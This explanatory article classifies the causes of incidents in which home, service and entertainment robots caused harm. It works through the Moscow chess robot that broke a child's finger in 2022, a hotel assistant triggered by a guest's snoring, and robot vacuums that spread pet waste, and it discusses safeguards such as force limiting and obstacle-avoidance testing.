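# Documented incidents of home, service and entertainment robots harming people or property

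## What counts as a robot incident and how its cause is classified

A robot incident is an event in which a robot's movement, or its failure to move, injures someone, damages property or blocks a person's way. Home, service and entertainment robots move at least partly on their own in homes and public places. They vacuum floors, mow lawns, carry groceries along pavements, patrol shopping centres and dance on stages.

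The cause of an incident is often unclear, even though the damage is usually obvious. If a robot runs into a child, for example, a wheel may have jammed, the software may have mistaken the child for empty floor, or the robot may have worked as intended but been designed without children in mind. Each cause calls for a different repair, so it matters which one occurred and what evidence supports that conclusion.

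### Which machines and which events

*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with "a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. Autonomy means doing the task based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment, at home or at work. ISO calls a manipulator that a person steers entirely from a distance a "robotic device", not a robot. The distinction is less clear when a machine drives itself most of the way and a remote operator drives the rest. A humanoid that performs for a crowd fits the service definition loosely at best, but untrained people stand within its reach, as they do with service robots, and this shared trait matters most for safety.

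Factory arms are treated separately mainly because they work in more controlled settings. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) points out that industrial robots typically work inside safety cages, among trained staff, in rooms laid out to suit the machine. Home and public robots operate around children, frail people and clutter, and their users get little preparation. Surgical robots work on a patient under a surgeon's control, and ISO counts medical robots as neither industrial nor service robots. They also have their own reporting channel. The US Food and Drug Administration collected 10,624 reports on robotic surgery between 2000 and 2013, including 144 deaths, over more than 1.75 million procedures. Cars have their own safety standards and, in the United States, a national investigator.

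No single safety standard covers all the remaining machines. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft revision of a 2014 standard, excludes toys, as well as cleaning robots and lawnmowers already covered by appliance standards. The draft has no requirements for robots in road traffic, although delivery robots have to cross streets. Its scope is also "limited primarily to human safety", so it largely excludes property damage, such as a broken window.

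Definitions of an incident differ too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU's AI Act and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, count only actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public register, also includes near misses. The definition of a robot incident given above covers actual harm and obstruction, and the robot does not have to use artificial intelligence. Mobile robots in the field often run only a few hours between failures, according to *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018), but a failure alone is not an incident. For example, a robot that stops in an empty corridor has not harmed anyone.

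### From sensor to motor

A robot of this kind repeats four steps: sensing, estimating, choosing and moving. Cameras, microphones, bumpers and range finders turn the surroundings into numbers. Software uses those numbers to estimate where the robot is, what is around it and what is moving. Planning software then chooses an action that serves the goal, and a controller sends commands to the motors. The lecture slides *Intro to Robot Systems* present this as a loop of sensing, thinking and acting that repeats until the task is done. Splitting "thinking" into estimating and choosing helps distinguish a false estimate from a bad goal, which are different mistakes.

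The estimate is always uncertain because sensors are noisy, drift, and register only part of the scene. The state of the world is "never perfectly known", according to robotics slides from the University of Washington. What a robot's software "takes to be true" is only a stored value, such as a label, a position or a predicted path, that represents a fact and guides the robot's next action.

Robots vary widely in how much information they store. Grieman, in *We need to investigate when robots cause accidents*, contrasts a vacuum cleaner that turns in a random direction whenever it bumps into something with one that maps the room and plans a route. The first makes almost no estimates that could be wrong.

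Six kinds of cause can enter the chain. The table shows each with the same imaginary delivery robot on a pavement.

| Cause | Step where it enters | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | Sensing or moving | A wheel motor seizes and the robot swerves into a pedestrian |
| Control fault | Moving | The steering software overcorrects, and the robot weaves until it hits someone |
| Perception error | Estimating | The camera works, but the software labels a dark coat as shadow |
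| Situation misreading | Estimating | The software registers a pedestrian and predicts that she will walk on, when she has stopped to tie a shoe |
| No model of people | Estimating | The software stores only free and blocked ground, so a person and a bollard look the same to it |
| Misspecified goal | Choosing | The robot locates everyone correctly and waits, as instructed, across the ramp that a wheelchair user needs |

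Some of these categories are easy to confuse. A control fault is in the software, but it affects how the robot carries out a command, not how it interprets its surroundings. *RoboFAC* (2025), a dataset of failures by robot arms, has a similar class for execution errors, which come from physical imprecision, delay or misalignment during movement. A perception error requires a working sensor. Honig and Oron-Gilad use "fault" more widely, for anything that puts a system into an error state, and give the example of poor lighting that leads to a mistake in recognising a face. Under the table's definitions, this is a perception error because no part has stopped working. Broadly, a robot makes a perception error when it misses a person, and a situation misreading when it detects her but misjudges her.

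### Safeguards and operators

A missing safeguard is the lack of a force limit, contact sensor, barrier or stop button that would have prevented or reduced the harm, whatever its cause. It has a separate entry because it does not start an incident but allows the incident to cause harm, or more harm. For example, an arm too weak to bruise anyone is safe to stand beside even if its motor, object recogniser or goal goes wrong. Almost any injury would have been milder with a better barrier, so if "missing safeguard" were an alternative to the six causes and each incident could have only one label, nearly every incident would get that label and the classification would show little about what started them.

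Accident investigators have long thought of safety as depending on several layers of defence, each with holes, so that an accident happens when the holes line up. Winfield and colleagues describe this as the "Swiss cheese" model. ISO's draft has the same structure, with a separate heading for safeguarding under many hazards, from collisions to the robot's autonomous decisions. It also treats stopping, speed control, force control and object sensing as safety functions in their own right.

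Operator error also gets its own entry. Honig and Oron-Gilad borrow four types from the psychology of human error: slips (pressing the wrong button), lapses (forgetting to switch the robot off), mistakes (intentionally doing the wrong thing, believing it is right) and violations (deliberately steering the robot into a wall). Any of them can accompany a broken wheel or a false estimate. Winfield and colleagues cite a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with industrial robots and manipulators between 1989 and 2006. Only about a fifth happened while the machine was running automatically and undisturbed, many happened while somebody was troubleshooting, and inadequate safeguarding was a frequent factor. The same paper discusses "moral crumple zones", in which a human operator absorbs the blame for errors that were only partly in that person's control, so an investigation that finds operator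 error should still examine the machine.

One incident can have several causes, as in a fictional accident that Winfield and colleagues work through. Rose, an elderly woman, falls from a chair in her kitchen, and her care robot raises no alarm. Repeated wiping with disinfectant has damaged the robot's sensors, its wireless link to the flat's other sensors keeps dropping out, and Rose has forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet. The robot did not cause the fall, but it failed to call for help, for several reasons. To decide which factors count as causes of that failure, the investigators apply a counterfactual test from why-because analysis, asking whether the outcome would still have followed without each factor.

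### The questions, in order

The same questions serve for any incident, in this sequence:

1. Did every part and every controller do what its designers intended? If not, the cause is a hardware fault or a control fault.
2. If they did, what did the software take to be true, and was it false? A false value for an object or a signal, or a person taken for something else, is a perception error. A false value for what a detected person is doing, or will do next, is a situation misreading. If the software had no value for people at all, the entry is "no model of people".
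3. If what the software took to be true was true, what did the goal leave out?
4. Whatever the answer so far, was a safeguard missing, and did an operator make a mistake?
5. How does anyone know?

An investigation starts with the robot's parts because a problem with them can look like a software fault. Rose's robot was producing erroneous sensor data because a cleaner had wiped its sensors with disinfectant. An investigator who began with the software would find that the robot had a false picture of the flat, record a "perception error", and send programmers to fix a recogniser that was working correctly.

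The answer to the last question is a grade for the evidence about the cause. The highest grade is for an official or independent investigation. The second is for the operator's own statement, which is often well informed because the company has the logs, but seldom impartial because it is also liable. The third is for inference from video or witnesses, and the lowest is for incidents whose cause is unknown. The grade doesn't cover whether the incident happened, since a video can prove that a robot hit someone without showing why.

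In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) used press reports to label the causes of incidents in the AI Incident Database. They found that a system's purpose is nearly always known and that how it was built can often be determined, but that deciding why it failed takes expert judgement. They therefore marked every label "known" or "potential". Across their first 41 incidents, slightly more than half of the labels were only potential. Each incident also had 3.8 technical causes on average, so it is wrong to expect a single cause per incident.

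Because witnesses are unreliable, Winfield and colleagues want investigators to corroborate their accounts with physical evidence wherever possible. They propose that every robot carry an "ethical black box", which would record sensor inputs, motor commands and high-level decisions, much like an aircraft's flight recorder. Without a recorder and access to its data, outsiders depend on the manufacturer's goodwill. Researchers have tried the idea in mock accidents. In one, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers investigated a staged accident with a wearable robot using both interviews and the recorder's data.

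People will disagree about how to classify an incident even when the evidence is good. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

### A worked example: the snoring guest

The Henn na ("Strange") Hotel in Sasebo, Japan, opened in 2015 as the world's first robot hotel. Each room had a doll-shaped assistant called Churi that could exchange greetings and adjust the heating and lights on spoken command. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Robot Hotel Loses Love for Robots* (2019), a guest named Yoshihisa Ishikawa woke every few hours to hear it say, "Sorry, I couldn't catch that. Could you repeat your request?" By six in the morning he had realised that his heavy snoring was setting it off. The AI Incident Database lists the hotel's troubles as incident 346.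 Nothing moved and nobody was hurt, so this is not a robot incident as defined above, which makes it a convenient case for practising classification.

The parts were apparently working, since the microphone registered a sound, the loudspeaker played a reply, and nobody reported a defect. This doesn't confirm that they were free of faults, given that another guest, in 2016, thought about half of the hotel's small dancing robots were broken or out of charge.

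The wording of Churi's reply suggests that its software classed the snoring as a request it could not make out. There was no request, so this was a perception error: the sensor worked, but the software misinterpreted its output. Calling it a situation misreading, in which the robot took a sleeping man for a talking one, would require a robot that detects people, and nothing in the account indicates that Churi registered guests as anything more than sound.

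The cause could instead be a misspecified goal. Perhaps the software stored only something like "sound, not understood", which was true, and followed a rule to ask again at any hour of the night. In that case, its goal didn't take people's sleep into account. Only someone who knew how Churi's software worked could tell which explanation is right.

The separate entries are easier to fill in. A safeguard was missing, because Ishikawa was not sure how to turn the device off, and an obvious switch or a silent night setting would have let him sleep whatever the cause. No one reported an operator's mistake. The snoring explanation is the inference of one witness, who was asleep at the relevant moments, and the newspaper printed it without citing any log or statement from the manufacturer. The evidence therefore supports only "perception error, probably, on a witness's inference". The hotel later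 removed Churi, along with more than half of its 243 robots.

### Why "mechanical or misread" is too coarse

A control fault or a misspecified goal can cause harm even when no part of the robot has broken and its software has interpreted its surroundings correctly. After an accident, people tend to ask whether the robot broke or misinterpreted its surroundings, which leaves out both of these causes.

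Engineers of automated cars distinguish dangers caused by a malfunction from those that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. The older discipline, functional safety, deals with malfunctioning components. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) calls it "inward looking". A newer discipline deals with dangerous behaviour by a vehicle in which nothing has malfunctioned. Its ISO standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), separates systems that perform their specification too poorly from systems whose specification was itself insufficient. A perception error is an example of poor performance, while a goal that leaves out wheelchair users is an insufficient specification that even a perfect camera would not fix.

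The two-way choice is hardest to apply to a robot that never represents people at all. A useful test is whether a better version of the existing recogniser could have given the right answer. It could for a robot that took a pedestrian's coat for shadow. It could not for a robot whose software has no category for a person, and the remedy there is to add a way of detecting people or to keep them out of reach. One can argue that such a robot also misreads, because it moves on the false assumption that the space is empty, but then a garage door misreads the car it closes on, and the term no longer separates one cause from another. If the robot is also wrong about an object, both classifications apply. The chess-playing robot that broke a boy's finger in Moscow in 2022 is a hard case of this kind.

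## The Moscow chess robot that broke a boy's finger (2022)

On 19 July 2022, a chess-playing robot arm at the Moscow Open gripped the finger of its seven-year-old opponent and, by nearly all accounts, broke it. The Russian news channel Baza named the boy as Christopher and said he was one of the 30 strongest players under nine in Moscow. Gulf News reported that he was one of three children playing the robot at once. Baza also published a video, and chess officials, journalists and roboticists have drawn different conclusions from it about what the arm was doing and who was at fault.

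### The capture on d1

The accident happened in the middle of a capture. People usually capture in one quick movement, but an arm with a single gripper has to make two trips. It carries the captured piece off the board, then fetches its own piece and sets it down on the vacated square. Between the trips, the square is empty. McGourty, in *Chess robot breaks boy's finger*, and Nerdist give the clearest accounts of what happened in that gap:

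1. The arm lifted a piece from d1, a square on the edge of the board, and took it away.
2. The boy recaptured at once, moving a piece of his own onto d1. The robot had not yet put its piece there, so its turn was not over.
3. The arm came back down to d1, where the boy's hand still was, and the gripper trapped his finger.
4. Adults ran over and freed him.

The video shows the robot's minders frantically pressing buttons on a tablet to release the boy, according to Information Age (2022). A woman and then three men rushed in, according to The Irish Times' *Chess robot grabs and breaks finger of seven-year-old opponent*. The Washington Times (2022) estimated that freeing the finger took about 15 seconds.

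Sources disagree about the date and the injury. CBS News' *Chess-playing robot breaks 7-year-old boy's finger during match in Russia* and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 241* put the accident on Thursday 21 July, but Baza published the video that day, so both probably mistook the publication date for the accident date. ChessTech's *Robot squeezes finger* (2022) called the fracture a false report, without offering evidence. But Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, told the state news agency TASS that the robot broke the finger and the boy finished the tournament in a cast while volunteers wrote down his moves. Lazarev had no obvious reason to exaggerate an injury at a tournament in his own city, so the finger probably was broken.

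### The machine and its earlier games

Lazarev's federation had rented the robot. Konstantin Kosteniuk, a former air force engineer and the father of former women's world champion Alexandra Kosteniuk, built it in 2006, according to *Dvorkovich, Chess Robot Go 1-1* in The Moscow Times. He seems to have adapted a factory arm. ChessBase (2010) described an industrial robot connected to a chess program, and the manufacturing magazine Assembly described the 2022 machine as a six-axis tabletop arm with a two-finger gripper. Such arms usually follow set paths and often have no sensors to detect people nearby, according to BusinessGhana.

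The robot, nicknamed the Chess Terminator, could play up to three people at a time, Kosteniuk's daughter wrote in 2011. Its opponents included children from early on. At an exhibition in Moscow in June 2010, it played a grandmaster, a presidential adviser and a seven-year-old girl. On one board, someone had placed the robot's king and queen on each other's squares, and the robot played on from the wrong position and lost its queen. The arm also froze mid-move while holding a pawn, and the robot was slow to turn from board to board. Kalmykova (2010) reports in *Chess grand masters outsmart robot* that in a return match the three players agreed to move simultaneously, and the robot could not finish the games.

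In November 2010, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, played the robot at a reception in Moscow while Magnus Carlsen watched. Kramnik placed a pawn halfway between two squares, which Chess in Translation recorded as "a6.5", and the arm froze for a while. When it paused again later, he held out his hand to offer a draw. The robot played on and, according to McGourty, he had to pull his hand away very fast. A reader of the New Atlas article *'Chess Terminator' robot takes on former champ Kramnik in blitz match* objected that it exaggerated the near miss.

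New Atlas also reported that the pieces carried sensors, so the robot could detect when somebody moved one, but that it had no camera or other optical device. This accounts for both episodes with Kramnik. The arm stopped when a pawn was between two squares because the software had to assign every pawn to a square, but it didn't stop for a hand because it could not detect hands.

### Was the arm finishing its move or reaching for a piece?

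According to McGourty, Nerdist and ChessTech, the robot's arm was still completing its own move. It returned to d1 to place its piece, and the boy's finger was in the way.

Others think the robot was reaching for a piece and closed on the finger instead. The Washington Times said the arm was going for the piece the boy had just set down. Silicon UK's *Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Boy's Finger* reports that Sergey Smagin, vice-president of the Russian Chess Federation, also thought it was trying to pick up another piece. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington gave a similar explanation in Michigan Public's *Are robots masters of strategy, and also grudges?* (2022). *A robot breaks a seven-year-old's finger* (O'Sullivan, 2022) mentions the more specific possibility that the robot mistook the finger for a chess piece.

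| | Completing its own move | Reaching for a piece |
|---|---|---|
| Why the arm went to d1 | To set down its own piece | To pick up the boy's piece, or a finger mistaken for one |
| What the software needed | Only the plan for a capture already under way | A record of the boy's move and a reply to it |
| Fit with the order of events | Good, because the robot's turn was unfinished | Poor, because no reply was due yet |
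| Fit with the grip on the finger | Poor, because the jaws should already have been holding a piece | Good, because the jaws would have been closing |

The timing in the video supports the first reconstruction. The BBC, The Irish Times and Information Age all describe the robot taking a piece, the boy moving, and the arm then coming down on his finger. If the arm had been reaching for the boy's piece, the software would have had to register his move, choose a reply and start carrying it out before the robot had put its own piece on the board.

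It isn't clear from the video, however, how the robot gripped the boy's finger. A gripper carrying a piece has its jaws closed around it and opens them to let go. The finger may have got wedged against the piece, or slipped between the jaws as they opened. Nerdist called it unclear how and why the robot grabbed the finger and held on.

The weakest explanation, although many people repeat it, is that the robot mistook the boy's finger for a pawn. A robot can only make that mistake if a sensor gives it data about the finger. The 2010 machine tracked its pieces through sensors and had no image to misinterpret. *Gambit*, a paper by Matuszek, Mayton and colleagues about their own chess robot, likewise reports that the robot arms shown in Russia in 2010 relied on instrumented chess sets. Such an arm moves to a square's position and opens or closes its gripper there, whatever is in the way. Kosteniuk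 could have added a camera by 2022. He had apparently changed the gripper, since New Atlas described three prongs in 2010 and Assembly described two fingers in 2022.

### Who was responsible for the boy's safety

Smagin blamed the boy, telling Baza, "There are certain safety rules and the child, apparently, violated them." He called the accident a coincidence and the robot "absolutely safe", though he said it might need an additional protection system.

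Lazarev agreed that the boy had hurried, but said the operators had apparently "overlooked some flaws" (translated in Angelova and McCluskey, 2022, *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament*). He said they would have to think about strengthening protection, and that his own federation had only rented the robot. Lazarev maintained that the children had heard the safety rules and knew to wait for the arm to finish, while Smagin thought children apparently needed more warning.

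Most of the roboticists and AI researchers who commented said the people who designed and ran the machine were responsible for safety. Universal Robots, which has a commercial interest because it sells arms designed to work beside people, called the criticism of the child "entirely unreasonable". It argued that whoever assembles a robot system should assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and that anyone could have foreseen that a chess player would concentrate on the game. Robophilosophy's *Chess Robot Breaks Finger of Young Opponent at the Moscow Open* argued that in such a setting the robot, not the human, should follow the safety rules. Toby Walsh, an AI professor interviewed in Smith's *Why did this chess-playing robot break a child's finger?* (2022), blamed the people who built the robot and those who turned it on at the tournament. Calo also attributed such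 accidents to people who program robots with too few safety features.

Not every engineer agreed. In *A robotic arm for playing chess*, Pațanghel and Breazu (2024) describe the accident as "considered mainly a human error", but they put a camera in the gripper of their own three-board robot and suggest using it to prevent injuries, among other things.

The rule was hard for a seven-year-old to follow with a clock running, although Smagin had a point that the robot had, by his account, played for about 15 years without hurting anyone. Smagin told RIA Novosti that the boy was probably in time trouble, The Moscow Times reported. The boy could break the rule just by playing an ordinary recapture slightly too early, onto a square that was empty because of the way the robot captures. Even Kramnik, an adult and lifelong chess player, had misjudged when the same inventor's robot would move. That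 near miss happened in public twelve years before the injury, so the danger to hands was not new.

O'Sullivan, a law lecturer at Monash University in Melbourne, writes that under Australian consumer law the manufacturer would ordinarily be liable for an injury like the boy's, but could escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available when it supplied the robot. That defence would be hard to make for a robot supplied after the Kramnik game. However, Russian law would govern the Moscow case.

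### Tracking hands and limiting force

Either of two established methods for letting a person and a robot arm share a space could have changed the outcome in Moscow. *Speed and separation monitoring* stops the robot before a person can reach it. *Power and force limiting* allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure.

Cheap equipment could already detect a hand over a chessboard in 2011, when Matuszek and colleagues built the chess robot Gambit. A depth camera of the kind sold with game consoles measured the distance to each point in view, and software used these measurements 15 times a second to work out which squares were occupied. The software paused this reading while a hand or another object was above the board.

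Gambit, as published, might still have hurt the boy. Matuszek and colleagues report that it paused reading the board when it detected a hand, but they don't report that the arm stopped. The camera was also mounted facing backwards on the robot's rotating torso, so the arm had to turn away from the board for the camera to see it. The robot could therefore have missed a hand that arrived in the middle of a capture, as happened in Moscow. It would have needed to keep watching the board during its own move and stop its motors when it detected a hand.

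Some later robots detect people nearby and stop or move to avoid them. In *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (2025), a camera system locates 21 points on a worker's hand and stops a knife-holding robot as soon as any of them enters a warning zone. *RHINO* (2025) describes a humanoid that halts when a person's hands come too close to its arms and continues once they have moved away. The nearest parallel to the Moscow game is *HARMONIOUS* (2023), in which a humanoid played a children's board game against a man who often cheated by pushing the robot away or covering part of the table with his hands. Its software combined vision, proximity sensing and touch, and treated whatever it detected as an obstacle for the arms to avoid. The robot finished the game without endangering him.

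A chess robot could stop for anything above the board other than its own arm, without having to recognise hands. That is safer than relying on software to tell a finger from a pawn. Gambit's recogniser mislabelled 4 of 59 chess pieces in a test, even though pieces stay still and hands move. Factories often use a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when something crosses them, as *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) explains. In chess this would cause little delay, because the players take turns anyway. A robot playing on three boards would need a separate curtain for each, or one child reaching in would stop the arm for everyone.

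If the Moscow robot had worked this way, the arm would have stopped above the boy's hand when he reached over d1. Once he withdrew his hand, the software would have detected his piece on the square where the robot was meant to place its own, and it could have prompted him to correct the position, as Gambit did after an illegal move.

Power and force limiting takes effect after contact. At MIRMI, a robotics institute of the Technical University of Munich, the researcher Robin Kirschner tests arms that stop or otherwise react when they touch an obstacle. One arm has torque sensors in all seven joints, and its software uses their readings to estimate the force the arm exerts. Some arms estimate this force from motor current instead, which Kirschner has found less accurate. By about a year after the accident, the group had tested 11 robot systems, partly to find out how much contact force a person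 can take without injury.

An arm that stops on contact could still stop with its gripper shut on a finger, so the grip needs its own force limit, which many grippers have as a setting. After the gripper of a small ABB robot cracked one of its own fingers while closing on a wooden brick, someone on the company's forum advised the user to limit the closing force to the most that the object requires. A chess piece needs very little force. Two jaws hold a piece by friction if 2μF is at least the piece's weight, where F is the force of each jaw and μ is the coefficient of friction. For a heavy king of 100 grams, which weighs about 1 newton, and a μ of 0.5, each jaw must press with 1 newton. Even ten times that force, to allow for fast movement, is about the weight of a litre of water and is unlikely to break a finger.

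Softer jaws help too. Gambit's had rubber tips stretched over a hollow frame, and *Robotska sodelovalna aplikacija za igranje šaha* (Reshkov, Kmecl and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaborative arm with custom soft fingers that plays on an electronic board. The squeeze alone may not have broken the boy's finger in Moscow. The arm may have pressed the finger against the board, or the finger may have broken as adults pulled it out. A safe design would therefore limit the force of the arm as well as the grip, and would let go after unexpected contact. These choices now affect homes as well as tournaments. The heise online article *Chess robot SenseRobot moves real pieces* reported that a children's version of one such robot was due in 2026.

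### Cause and evidence

Nobody has reported a broken part in the robot. The grandmaster Sergey Karjakin blamed "some kind of software error or something", but he was clearly guessing. A control fault could have kept the gripper shut, as the arm had once frozen while holding a pawn.

More probably the arm did what its designers intended, and the main cause was that its software had no model of people or their hands. The software may also have treated d1 as free after the boy had put his piece there. If the board reported the new piece and the software misinterpreted the signal, that was also a perception error. If the software didn't check the board until its own move was over, it was using old information. Checking the square just before the arm came down might have spared this boy, whose piece was apparently already on it, but it would not protect a child whose hand is hovering over an empty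 square.

The robot lacked a needed safeguard, since its gripper held a child's finger hard enough to injure it and did not let go by itself. The reason the arm moved to d1 is harder to establish. If Lazarev was right about the overlooked flaws, the operators' mistake was to let children play within reach of the robot with no protection beyond an instruction to wait.

The video and an official's confirmation are strong evidence that the accident happened, but its cause has only been inferred from the video and from witnesses. Lazarev and Smagin spoke for chess federations, not the robot's operators, and BusinessGhana noted that it was unclear what explanation, if any, the robot's creators had offered. The AI Incident Database lists the developer as unknown, although the chess press had named Kosteniuk. The database's automatic label for the incident, "lack of capability or robustness", would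 fit almost any robot accident.

Lazarev said that the boy's parents wanted to contact the public prosecutor's office, and The Irish Times reported that they had. An official investigation could have established more about the accident, but no result is on record, and the database's entry links only to news reports from 2022. If the robot's controller kept a log, it might show whether the jaws were opening or closing when the boy's finger came between them.

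## Robot vacuums that spread pet waste and caught a sleeper's hair

Robot vacuums are light and slow, so they usually do only minor harm, but two incidents made news in several countries. In 2016, a Roomba, the vacuum made by the American company iRobot, spread dog waste through a family's house in Arkansas. In 2015, another company's vacuum caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor in South Korea. Nobody reported a broken part in either machine. As with the chess robot in Moscow, the incidents happened mostly because of what the machines could not detect.

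### The Newtons' Roomba

Jesse and Kelly Newton of Little Rock had set their Roomba to clean the house at 1:30 every morning. They had a four-year-old son, Evan, and a year-old rescue puppy, Evie. According to Splinter, Evie relieved herself on a rug one night between midnight and the start of the Roomba's run.

Most details of the rest of the night come from Jesse Newton's Facebook post, which BuzzFeed News' *This Couple Learned The Hard Way* quotes at length. The robot left waste on floorboards, furniture legs, carpets, rugs and toy boxes. Its checkered wheel treads printed trails 25 feet (about 7.6 metres) long. Newton found out when Evan climbed into his parents' bed smelling of waste. He then discovered the robot in the middle of the floor, caked in waste, with a green light that suggested it was working normally. He spent three hours cleaning the boy, the carpets and the machine, and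 the store later replaced the Roomba under a lifetime warranty. People shared the post more than 300,000 times.

Newton was writing to amuse his friends and may have embellished the story, but according to Gizmodo Australia, an iRobot spokesman told the Guardian, "Quite honestly, we see this a lot." He advised owners not to schedule cleaning if their dogs might leave such a mess.

### How a working vacuum spreads a mess

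Simple robot vacuums steer by bumping into obstacles and turning. *우리집 청소박사 로봇청소기*, an introduction to cleaning robots by Nam, a Korean official, describes a machine that changes direction when it detects an obstacle ahead. Models detect obstacles by touch, light or ultrasound, or by a combination of these.

The touch sensor is usually the whole front of the robot, which is a movable bumper. Lanctot explains in *Obstacle Avoidance*, a guide to the robot vacuum tests at the review site RTINGS.com, that a heavy object triggers the sensor by pushing the bumper in. Some robotic lawnmowers also detect obstacles by touch. Light-based proximity sensors work at short range and usually at very low resolution, so they pick up large objects.

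Dog waste is small and light, so it gives way before it can push in a robot vacuum's bumper. It also lies too low for a coarse proximity sensor to detect reliably, so the robot gets no signal to turn. The brush smears the waste, the wheel treads pick it up, and the robot continues across the floor, leaving a print with each turn of the wheels. Splinter reported that the Newtons' Roomba did not detect the waste.

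The damage was worse because a basic robot vacuum is designed to cover the whole floor. eufy's *Can a Robot Vacuum Avoid Dog Poop?* describes the company's cheaper "Bounce" models as turning at obstacles in a random pattern that eventually covers every area. Whether a robot moves at random or in neat rows, the more floor it covers, the further it spreads whatever is on its wheels. If the motor had seized, the Newtons would have avoided most of the cleaning. The green light also fits this explanation, since the robot had apparently completed its run and could not measure whether the floor was cleaner than before.

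### Recognising waste with a camera

iRobot tried other sensors before it settled on a camera. Its co-founder and then chief executive, Colin Angle, said that the company had experimented with sensors for pressure and odour and that these had not worked, according to Del Castillo (2021), in *Good News*. The Roomba j7+, which went on sale in September 2021, used image recognition instead:

1. A camera on the front of the robot photographs the floor ahead.
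2. A classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, labels what is in the picture. It has learned the categories from many example images, including images of pet waste.
3. If the label is "pet waste", the planning software steers the robot around it.
4. The robot sends the owner a photograph through an app, so that someone can clean up.

The detour in the third step changes the robot's goal as well as its route, because the robot now deliberately leaves a patch of floor uncleaned. Preventing the accident required both a camera and this rule, since the camera alone would only have recorded it and a robot with only a bumper could not have used the rule.

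The label matters because a vacuum needs to keep farther from some objects than others. Lanctot notes that it should stay well clear of pet waste but can pass close to a shoe. If it kept the same wide distance from everything, it would miss large areas of floor.

To train the classifier, iRobot built a library of photographs of real and fake waste. Employees photographed their own pets' waste from several angles, and the company moulded more examples from Play-Doh. Reports differ on the number. Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop* reports that Angle told The Verge he didn't know the number but put it at "many, many thousands". The headline of Boing Boing's *iRobot built over 100 models of dog poop* gives a much lower figure. Both could be right if a hundred or so designs produced thousands of copies or photographs, but Angle was speaking loosely,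 and neither number measures how well the classifier works.

The remedy of training on pictures of real homes puts privacy at risk. IBM recounts that somebody posted on Facebook a photograph a Roomba had taken of a woman on the toilet. OECD's *Robot Vacuum Data Leak Exposes User Privacy Risks* (2023) describes a leak of intimate pictures, including one of a woman in a bathroom, from a company's data for developing robot vacuums. These leaks are not robot incidents as defined here, but they resulted from that remedy.

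Cameras also work poorly in the dark, which matters for a robot that starts at 1:30 in the morning, so some models carry lamps. Others measure an object's shape instead of relying on a picture. Eufy's S1 Pro uses infrared stereo vision and, in the company's own tests, detected various obstacles larger than an inch in each direction. Such a robot can avoid an object without identifying it, but it may still run over waste less than an inch high.

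### iRobot's promise under a new owner

iRobot introduced the Pet Owner Official Promise (P.O.O.P.) with the j7+. Under this guarantee, the company replaces the robot for free if it runs into solid cat or dog waste within a year of purchase. Angle presented the offer as a sign that the company was convinced it had the problem under control.

The conditions narrow the promise considerably. iRobot's terms for Australia and New Zealand exclude waste that is not solid, waste from other animals, hairballs and vomit. They also exclude any payment for carpets, floors or cleaning, so the Newtons would have received a new Roomba, which they got anyway, and nothing for the rest of the house. The owner must report the incident within seven days and supply pictures of the soiled robot. The promise is void if the owner uses the robot with the avoidance feature off. Even with the feature on, the robot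 does not look for waste or cables during a mapping run, when it first learns the layout of the home, according to the Australian edition of iRobot's *Introducing our promise to you & your pets*.

iRobot has since changed hands. It went through bankruptcy proceedings, and on 23 January 2026 Picea, the Chinese company that had been its main contract manufacturer and a lender to it, acquired all of its shares, as iRobot (2026) announced. The announcement covers the protection of customers' data in detail but doesn't mention the promise.

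The promise has nevertheless survived the takeover, although its coverage depends on the country:

- In February 2026, iRobot's terms for Britain and eight other European countries covered the j7 and j7+ only.
- In May 2026, the American promise page, also called iRobot's *Introducing our promise to you & your pets*, was still online and named only the j7+.
- In July 2026, the terms for Australia and New Zealand listed ten models, with six months' cover for refurbished ones.

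Coverage of the newest machines is less certain. *iRobot's New Roombas Can Clean Carpets 3x Deeper Than Older Models* (Davis, 2026) describes the Roomba Max 875, which navigates with lidar (a laser that measures distances) and avoids obstacles with front cameras. iRobot launched it in September, after the July list, so its absence from that list doesn't mean the company has refused to cover it.

### What independent tests measure

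RTINGS.com tests how well robot vacuums avoid obstacles, using a method Lanctot described in June 2025. Testers lay a carpet over half of a room and put the same objects in the same places every time. The bare half has a pair of shoes, a flat sock, a loosely coiled extension cord, a steel pet bowl and a small pile of fake pet waste. The carpeted half has shoes, a sock, a USB cord and a second pile of fake waste. The robot cleans the room three times, and its worst run determines the score.

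For every object, the testers record whether the robot avoided it and whether they had to intervene. Even brief contact with the waste counts as an intervention. Performance on bare floor makes up 56% of the score and on carpet 40%, with each share split equally between avoidance and intervention. The remaining 4% is a bonus for robots that always avoid the pet waste.

A robot can therefore earn a high overall score and still fail to avoid pet waste, the failure that a pet owner most wants to prevent. If points rise in proportion to each rate, a robot that avoids everything except the waste on the bare floor loses a fifth of the 56 points, or 11.2, for hitting one of five objects. It loses another 4 for the missed bonus, but still scores about 85 out of 100. A buyer with a puppy would do better to check the result for waste itself or watch the testers' video of the runs.

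Lanctot reports that the best models improve with each generation and that their technology is reaching cheaper ones. But Davis, who reviews vacuums for Gizmodo, writes that his experience with similarly equipped machines has made him wary of them.

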